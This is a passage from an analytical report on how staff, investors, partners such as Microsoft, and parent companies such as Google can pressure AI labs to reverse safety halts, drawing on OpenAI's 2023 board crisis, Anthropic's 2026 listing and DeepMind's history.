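Employees can also undo a halt by leaving. Even if they leave the weights behind, they know which training methods worked and which failed, and another company with enough computing power could use that knowledge to build a similar model. When OpenAI's staff threatened to go to Microsoft in November 2023, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University predicted that OpenAI would become "a shell of what it once was". She also suggested, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, that removing Altman might move the rush to commercialise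 AI elsewhere without slowing it.

### The letter of 20 November 2023

The letter began circulating on Monday 20 November, three days after the board dismissed Altman. The employees demanded that the directors reinstate him and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to run, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

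Most of their complaints were about the board's conduct. They wrote that executives had repeatedly asked for specific facts and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their most serious charge, that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect. Such a remark would alarm employees because it meant the board might sacrifice their jobs and stock for reasons it had not explained.

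Early on Monday the letter had 505 signatures, when reports put the staff at about 700. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Sutskever signed while he was still a director, after staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides. Murati's signature probably influenced more people. Her colleagues didn't know she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. They saw that the executive the board had chosen to replace him wanted him back.

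The Irish Times reports that the directors were ready to find out how many employees would really quit. They settled the next day, so the number who would have left is unknown.

### Why the threat was credible

On Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to Gulf News. The offer let them threaten to leave together and keep working on the same technology at Microsoft.

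Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's employees was less solid than it looked. Wccftech relays accounts from unnamed employees that Microsoft had promised to match their pay only verbally, and that nobody wanted to work there. One doubted that Microsoft would compensate them for the OpenAI equity they would lose. But Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Other AI companies were also recruiting. The employees may have been bluffing about joining Microsoft, but many could still have left OpenAI.

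OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The company was in the middle of a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors. A group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Best of AI. That was over three times its valuation eight months earlier, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though former employees and investors expected to sell some of it.

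The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reports that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. They could not easily sell to anyone else. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that the private market for OpenAI's shares had dried up on the day of the dismissal. The tender offer resumed after Altman returned, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) confirmed in February that OpenAI had completed it at the planned valuation.

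The tender offer explains why employees demanded Altman's return better than it explains why they threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They would probably have lost the chance to sell their shares whether they stayed at OpenAI without him or left with him, so their best chance of saving the sale was to get him back.

### Why almost everyone signed

The evidence that pay mattered is circumstantial. The sale was weeks away, and the employees demanded the one outcome that would save it. Checking whether employees who signed early held more stock would be a good way to test this.

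There is also some evidence of loyalty. Several employees posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and the researcher Noam Brown wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". But they posted these messages when Altman seemed likely to be their boss again, at either OpenAI or Microsoft, so praising him publicly carried little risk.

The employees gave distrust of the board as their reason, and they had grounds for it. Even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, wrote that they had handled the removal "very badly", and he promised an independent investigation. He also said the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety", so employees who cared about safety had no particular danger to weigh against the harm to the company. Still, Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence and signed anyway, so an explanation would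 not have won everyone over.

Some employees told reporters they had felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech. That pressure must have grown during the day, because once 700 people had signed, the remaining 70 were easy to identify, and Altman might soon be deciding on their promotions.

Distrust and money can explain how the letter reached 500 names so quickly, but many of the last 200 people probably signed because of pressure from colleagues. If so, the final 97% overstates how firmly the staff opposed the board. The directors could have weakened the opposition by publishing their evidence and by saying that OpenAI would try to complete the share sale whoever was chief executive, although the sale would also have needed Thrive's agreement.

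### When staff push for caution

Employees have also pressed AI companies to be more careful. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he gave up equity to keep his freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI could carry on without them, and their departures may have made a later halt harder because the company lost some of the people most likely to support one. In April 2025, former employees signed a letter to California's attorney general opposing OpenAI's plan to change its for-profit structure (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*), but they could no longer put pressure on the company by withholding their work.

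A much larger group spoke up in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,224 a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

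Signing the letter was safe for employees at OpenAI and Anthropic. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that both companies welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, so its employees may have taken more of a risk, though the chief scientist of its Superintelligence Lab also signed.

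The 2026 letter is weaker evidence of support for a halt than the number of signatures suggests. As thezvi points out, the employees asked for ways to slow down in future, not for a slowdown now. They also wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as a company halting by itself would have to do. The 1,224 signers came from nearly a dozen companies, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than a quarter of its staff that September.

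Jacob Coxon gave up more to protest. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have become his to keep, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and suggested that companies might need to pause work on making models more capable. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that the race would make it cut corners. He still has a financial interest in AI because he owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

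Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. A board that wanted a halt would need people like Hubinger to voice such concerns while they still worked there.

| Action | What employees wanted | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
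| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | Nothing in the end; their jobs and the share sale if the board had let them leave |
| Kokotajlo's resignation, 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | His job and, by his account, his equity |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | Little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which welcomed the letter |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | More coordination and possibly a pause | His job and his unvested Anthropic equity |

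### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic's employees have far more at stake than OpenAI's did in 2023. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held stock options and restricted stock units (shares they receive after meeting certain conditions) worth about $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Subtracting what employees must pay to use their options would lower the total by only about $5 billion.

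Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports Hill's estimate that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, so almost all the staff would notice a fall in the share price. If a halt lowered the price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper.

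Kreps told NPR that so much wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". That wealth could also make a halt easier for staff to accept. An engineer who has already sold $5 million of stock can better afford to lose some of the rest, or to resign if the company ignores a danger.

A mass walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened would be expensive at Anthropic. Reuters' figures imply that about $46 billion of option gains had not yet vested on 30 September, and the restricted stock units were worth about another $85 billion at the listing price. A rival would need to offer roughly $25 million per person to hire the whole staff and replace what they would forfeit. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few employees had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving.

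Employees who oppose a halt are therefore more likely to stay and try to reverse it. They could, for instance, side with the founders against the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Employees who pledge stock to charity gain less from a higher share price, but they still care about it. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. People who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Suppose an employee in this group has $40 million of vested stock and pledges $20 million. The company would add $60 million, so charities would receive $80 million. If a halt then lowered the share price by 10%, the employee would lose $2 million and the charities $8 million. An employee who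 expected the donation to save lives might oppose the halt more strongly than one who planned to buy a house with the money.

But many of the donations will probably go to AI safety groups, whose funders may be more sympathetic to a halt than most shareholders. The pledges are also small compared with what employees keep. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $23 billion, or roughly a tenth of the staff's holdings.

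Limits on selling matter more in the first few months after the IPO. Reuters reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the board ordered a halt before then, it would face employees who held valuable shares but had sold few of them. Some do have cash from a tender offer in April 2026, when shareholders, including current and former employees, sold $4.66 billion of stock at about $26 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

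After these first sales, most employees will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before selling. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that this lets executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, because employees can't rush to sell when they hear bad news. A board that wants to avoid OpenAI's mistake of 2023 could therefore show engineers the test results behind a halt on the day it orders the halt, with less fear that some of them would trade on the results.

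## Keeping investors and commercial partners

None of OpenAI's investors could vote on Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and only Microsoft had much power over what happened next. Microsoft had promised OpenAI money it had not yet paid, ran the data centres, held a licence to the models and could afford to hire the whole staff. The other investors could threaten to sue or to pull out of the tender offer.

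Investors could use the same means to oppose a halt. The licence would then matter even more, because a partner that can run a model on its own servers may be able to keep selling it after the company has stopped.

### What Microsoft held over OpenAI

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, including $10 billion in January 2023. The day after Altman's dismissal, Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion. It was paying in instalments, many of them in cloud computing instead of cash. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and was reportedly taking in about $80 million a month by November 2023. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, thought it unclear whether the company could survive without Microsoft's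 payments.

OpenAI also trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and chips were too scarce for it to move quickly to another supplier. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft could cut off OpenAI's access to the computers and seriously damage the company before its lawyers could get to court.

Doing so would have hurt Microsoft too, because it had built the models into Windows, Office and GitHub. But according to Albergotti, Microsoft's intellectual property rights would let it keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the partnership broke down. So if the board had withdrawn GPT-4, Microsoft might have gone on selling it. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Those people would have made it easier for Microsoft to continue the research alone.

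Microsoft also had some formal rights. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, describes a June 2019 OpenAI memo that gave investors approval over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Investors' say depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft's 85% share of contributions gave it an effective veto. These examples don't include stopping a model. But if the right still applied in 2023, Microsoft could have blocked the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend.

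The directors' one contractual threat against Microsoft was to declare that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have ended Microsoft's access to future models. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might make that declaration prematurely (Fortune, 2025). In 2023 the threat would have been weak, because Microsoft would have kept the existing models and the directors would have struggled to argue that GPT-4 could do most intellectual work as well as people.

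### What the investors did in November 2023

Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. GeekWire reports that by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had designed a subsidiary to employ Altman and prepared the papers to file on Monday morning. On Sunday night Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

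Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including the equity employees would give up. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, or about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Employees who doubted that Microsoft would make up for their lost equity seem to have underestimated the company.

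Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She has an interest in blaming outside pressure for the board's defeat, but the timing supports her account, since the board settled two days after Nadella announced the hiring.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he offered to hire OpenAI's employees to stop them from going to competitors, and that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". This is plausible, since Altman's return would save Microsoft $25 billion. But the offer gave Altman more bargaining power, whether or not Nadella intended it to.

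Microsoft also helped choose the new board. In text messages on 21 November, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about candidates. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to one name. GeekWire later reported that a less redacted version of the messages showed he meant Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. Smith called it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Summers still joined the board.

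Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" as directors because he didn't think the challenge was safety. To Microsoft, the problem was a board that had nearly destroyed its partner. But directors chosen to fix that problem may be less able to judge whether a model is dangerous, and both directors who had pressed Altman about safety reviews lost their seats.

Other investors had less influence. Thrive Capital and Tiger Global worked with Microsoft to bring Altman back, according to The Japan Times (2023). Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that the investors also wanted to replace the board and were already considering Bret Taylor, who became its chair.

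Some venture capital firms considered suing the directors, especially once Microsoft's offer threatened to leave the firms owning part of an empty company. According to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023), most had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which gave them a share of future profits but no control. *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy) quotes two law professors who doubted that a suit would succeed. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska said the investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue. Altman's return removed their main reason to sue.

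| Means of pressure | What investors did | What remained a threat, a report or a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft publicly stood by the partnership | Suspending Microsoft's next instalment |
| Computing | No known interruption | Withholding Microsoft's cloud credits |
| Licence | Microsoft kept its existing rights | Running the models without OpenAI |
| Hiring | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who left | Moving nearly the whole company to Microsoft |
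| Choice of directors | Microsoft's executives opposed some candidates and supported others | A formal veto, which Microsoft did not have |
| Lawsuit | Some investors took legal advice | Suing the directors |

The evidence for a plan to withhold computing is thin. techyes' *More on the pressure for openais board to restore sam altman* (2023) quotes a Forbes report that some investors hoped to make the board's position "untenable" through a staff revolt, withheld cloud credits and a possible lawsuit. The report describes what investors were considering, and Microsoft publicly took the opposite position. Nadella wrote on 19 November, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. He may not have needed to threaten anything, because the directors knew OpenAI was using Microsoft's computers.

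The directors told Microsoft so little that they made its intervention more likely. Nadella said he could not get a straight answer from them about the dismissal, and told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", as Confino reported. A board that orders a halt should tell its main partner on the same day which model it is stopping, why, for how long, and which services will continue. The partner may still object, but it will have less reason to prepare for the company's collapse.

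### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors can influence a company more quietly by setting conditions before they invest. In 2022, OpenAI employees had a revenue target of $100 million. According to Murati's deposition, Altman told them that Microsoft's Nadella and Scott had said OpenAI needed to hit the target to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. Delaying a product that year therefore risked the investment as well as the much smaller amount of revenue.

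Later investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its legal structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to news reports, could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, but said it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December. GeekWire reports that court documents also show a SoftBank-led financing depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year.

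The deadline gave power to anyone whose consent OpenAI needed. Microsoft had no votes, but one of its executives testified that its approval rights covered the restructuring, so it could hold up SoftBank's money by withholding consent. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum on 11 September 2025 that gave them 45 days to agree terms, and they closed the deal on 28 October, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

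The deadline probably also helped the attorneys general of Delaware and California win the governance commitments described earlier, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring plan. SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI complete the restructuring, which it could do while accepting those commitments.

A future investor could tie payment to a product in a similar way, for example by paying the next instalment only once a certain model is on sale. The safety committee should see any such contract before the company signs it, and should insist on a clause that extends the deadline if the committee orders a halt, so that no payment depends on overruling the committee.

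### What Microsoft gained and gave up

Under the October agreement, Microsoft gained a large ownership stake and longer access to OpenAI's technology, and in return gave OpenAI more freedom to work with others (OpenAI, 2025).

| Subject | What Microsoft gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 27% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $135 billion, with no cap on returns | Its claim to a share of profits under the earlier deals |
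| Models and products | Rights through 2032, including to models built after AGI | Rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel must verify any declaration | Nothing |
| Computing | OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business | The right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing |
| Freedom to work with others | Permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies | Some control over OpenAI, which can now develop products with third parties and publish the weights of some models |

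The agreement weakened OpenAI's bargaining position in a future dispute, because its directors can no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. However, they have less reason to fear losing their computing power, because no supplier can now shut OpenAI down as easily as Microsoft could have in 2023. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon later planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). But that investment would also give Amazon a financial stake in OpenAI's next release.

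The agreement also gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which include models meant only for research or internal deployment. This access lasts until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. The announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, but doesn't explain what happens if OpenAI's safety committee halts a model that Microsoft has a right to use. If Microsoft could release it anyway, the committee would have much less power. OpenAI should ask for a clause that makes a halt binding on every company licensed to use the model.

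Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can serve its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technological progress. The Decoder reports that the change removed the AGI clause altogether. A long halt would reduce these payments while it lasted, but if OpenAI would otherwise reach the cap before 2030, Microsoft might still receive the full amount later.

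The 2025 restructuring may have affected the nonprofit's directors more than the licence did. Luciano-Adams reports that under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit's fixed share of the profits was $6.08 billion, while Microsoft's was $92 billion. The nonprofit would also have received whatever remained after OpenAI had repaid its investors, but that was a distant prospect. It now owns shares worth nearly $200 billion, so a halt that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would cost it almost $20 billion on paper. The nonprofit now has much the same financial interest as the investors, who before 2025 had to put pressure on its directors from outside.

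### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing and another $26 billion in a private placement. Its public investors can't outvote the founders, because of the share classes described earlier. They can still sell their shares, and a lower share price affects the company.

If a halt lowered Anthropic's share price, existing owners would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money. At the listing price of $83, raising $10 billion would take about 120 million new shares. At a price 10% lower, it would take about 134 million. The founders would keep control either way, so the cost would put more pressure on them as owners and employers than as voters.

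Executives can add to the pressure by issuing guidance, or public forecasts of revenue or profit. If a forecast assumes that a new model goes on sale in March, withholding the model forces the company to lower or miss the forecast, and either can make the share price fall. US companies don't have to issue guidance. An AI company that does could leave unreleased models out of its forecasts, or explain from the start that safety tests may delay releases by several months.

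Anthropic's results for 2026, its first annual results as a listed company, will be an early test. Employees can sell another large part of their holdings once the company publishes them. If the board announced a halt just before then, it would be asking shareholders and staff to accept a loss at a particularly bad time. The board could make the decision easier by announcing well in advance that it won't time releases around financial results.

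Shareholders can also sue. Courts rarely overrule a board's business decisions, so shareholders have a better case over misleading statements than over the halt itself. If the share price falls after a halt, they are more likely to claim that the company knew about the danger earlier and misled them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would be adequate or that it would identify which capabilities need restricting. Such a general warning offers less protection if executives already know that a particular model is dangerous and keep telling investors its launch is on schedule.

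The threat of such a suit may help directors who want to act early, because halting a model and promptly explaining why is safer than halting it after months of reassuring statements. But lawyers may also advise executives to record less about risks or say less about them in public. The board should make clear that legal caution does not justify withholding test results from its safety committee.

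OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, so it can halt a model without an immediate public reaction from investors. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans, according to NPR. It still depends on private funding, and a company preparing to list has a strong reason to avoid bad news before it sets the share price. If OpenAI revives its plans, its directors should agree how they would handle a halt before they hire banks to sell the shares.

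### Investors kept paying despite halts

So far, halts have not driven investors away. Investors kept offering OpenAI money around the time in September 2026 when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that they did not see a pause for safety as a reason to abandon the company, although offers are weaker evidence than payments because investors can still add conditions or withdraw.

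OpenAI's business with Microsoft also continued to grow. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. OpenAI had paused some of its training during that quarter. If a halt cut this revenue by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $1 billion a quarter, or roughly 1% of its sales. Microsoft would certainly complain, but it could absorb that loss until the halt ended.

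Investors knew before Anthropic's listing that it had withheld Mythos from general release and had resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 and the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, NPR reports. Nine months later, Anthropic still raised more in its listing than any company had before. The Pentagon dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it is only indirect evidence about halts, but it shows that Anthropic could defy a powerful customer without losing access to capital.

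On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, then argued that its stronger financial position reinforced its resolve. The argument has some merit, because a company with more than $100 billion of new money can survive a delay that would have bankrupted OpenAI in 2023. But the pledge doesn't bind him, and he made it while investors were paying a record sum for his shares.

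Investors have mostly accepted halts that delayed future models while existing ones stayed on sale, and they expected those delays to end. Withdrawing a company's best-selling model for six months would test both their patience and Amodei's pledge much more severely.

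## When a parent company owns the laboratory

A parent company can give its laboratory orders, whereas Microsoft could only put pressure on OpenAI. If the parent owns all of the laboratory's shares, it appoints the leaders, pays for the computing, employs the staff and owns the models. Google has had this control over DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, since buying it in January 2014.

The laboratory's own directors have little legal power to resist the parent. In 1988 Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must run it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. In Britain, where DeepMind's founders set up their company, a majority shareholder can normally vote out any director. Directors can still refuse to break the law or resign publicly, but otherwise a safety committee inside a subsidiary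 has only the power the parent allows it.

Researchers have more bargaining power than directors, because the parent can't stop them from leaving. But they don't always leave because they want more caution. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who co-invented the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers blamed the wider loss of staff on poaching, frustration at falling behind on coding tests, and the chance to get shares in rivals before they went public. A parent that fears such losses may decide to release models faster.

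### What Google promised DeepMind

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature on the struggle for control of the laboratory. The founders asked for conditions, and Google agreed to create an ethics board and reportedly promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, an assessment of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

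Press accounts say that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, backed the ethics board and gave it control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If so, the founders had won a major concession on paper, but it would have done little to stop an ordinary product launch. Google has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell who could enforce it.

They also could not tell whether the board was working. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google who sat on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential because it was internal. According to later press accounts, the board met only once, in August 2015. Google never announced that the board had ended. A secret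 board can lapse in this way without anyone having to defend the decision.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021, as The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported the following month. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. He added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

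Google had a commercial reason to refuse DeepMind independence. As The Verge Today pointed out, Google had bought the laboratory and was still covering its losses. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and a Google company forgave it a debt of about £1.1 billion. Independence would have required Google to either keep funding research it no longer controlled or let DeepMind raise money elsewhere, and the founders could not force it to do either.

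DeepMind's health work was a smaller case, but outsiders could see more of it. In 2016 the company set up DeepMind Health, which built software for British hospitals, and invited a panel of outsiders to review it. It also promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the team behind Streams, the unit's app for doctors and nurses. Critics said this broke the promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and would decide how it was used.

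Google then disbanded the panel, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Its members had reportedly clashed with the company over their independence and access to information. Unlike the hospitals, which had enforceable contracts, the panel could only publish its opinion. Earlier that month, Google had scrapped its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an eight-member ethics panel for the whole company, after protests over some of its members. It had announced the council only a week before.

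In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. This time Hassabis gained power, at least at first. He became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and took charge of the models Google's products would depend on. He explained publicly that Google had to disrupt its own business before someone else did, and was "better off" doing so on its own terms (Fortune, 2026). Five months after ChatGPT took off, he told Mallaby more bluntly that "this is wartime", because OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

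DeepMind therefore entered the merger willingly, but the merger ended the separation from Google's products that had let it be cautious. A research laboratory can spend an extra six months on a system without disappointing any customers. Once DeepMind was responsible for Gemini, a delay to the model also meant a delay for Google Search, the company's cloud business and its chatbot.

| Arrangement | What Google or DeepMind promised | Legal form | Who ended it |
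|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board, 2014 | Oversight of DeepMind's most powerful AI | Reportedly a contract, which Google has not published | Nobody announced an end; the board reportedly met once |
| Independence talks, until 2021 | Nothing final; a spin-out and a nonprofit-style structure were among the options | No binding agreement known | Google |
| DeepMind Health, 2016 | Outside review, and patient data kept apart from Google's products | Public promises and hospital contracts; the panel could only advise | Google took over the team and disbanded the panel |
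| Separate laboratory, until 2023 | Its own leadership and research | Internal arrangement | Google, with Hassabis's support |

### Has Google overridden a safety judgement?

A parent company can take away a laboratory's independence without forcing it to release something dangerous. The record of Google's independence talks with DeepMind contains no case in which Google released a system that DeepMind had judged unsafe. Three episodes since 2023 come closer to such a case.

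**The disputed override before Bard's launch (2023).** After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). It launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The next month, The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed their risk assessment and removed the recommendation against release. Bloomberg also reported that she had overruled members of her team.

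Gennai confirmed that she had edited the document but rejected the accusation. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She argued that because Google was launching Bard as an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead, and a group of senior leaders made that decision. Her description of the rules is fair, but it means that the people who knew the risks best had no power to stop the launch. The leaders who had that power may not have read the reviewers' original recommendation.

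Of the three episodes, the Bard launch is most plausibly a documented override of a safety judgement. But it happened before the merger, and both the reviewers and the people who overruled them worked for Google. The launch is evidence of how the parent company behaved under competitive pressure, but offers little evidence of how Google treated DeepMind.

Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google had signed international commitments in Seoul the year before to be open about how it tested its most capable models. Fortune reported on 29 August that British lawmakers had accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay. Google said that the first version was experimental and that the company was honouring its commitments.

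The safety report was published late, but the breach is only alleged. No public evidence shows that anyone at DeepMind had advised against the release. The delay still matters, because outsiders can't question a company's safety judgement until they have seen it. A simple rule would be to publish the safety report on the day anyone outside the company gets the model, however the company labels the model.

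Google adopted its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. The principles listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google dropped the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, defended the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security.

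Google changed the policy openly, and Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, put his name to the change, so Google did not override him. The change still shows how a condition of sale can disappear. Once Hassabis changed his mind, only someone outside Google could have enforced the promise about military use that the founders reportedly obtained in 2014. The staff were in a weaker position than in 2018. After Google won a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, their leverage over its military work appeared limited, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind*.

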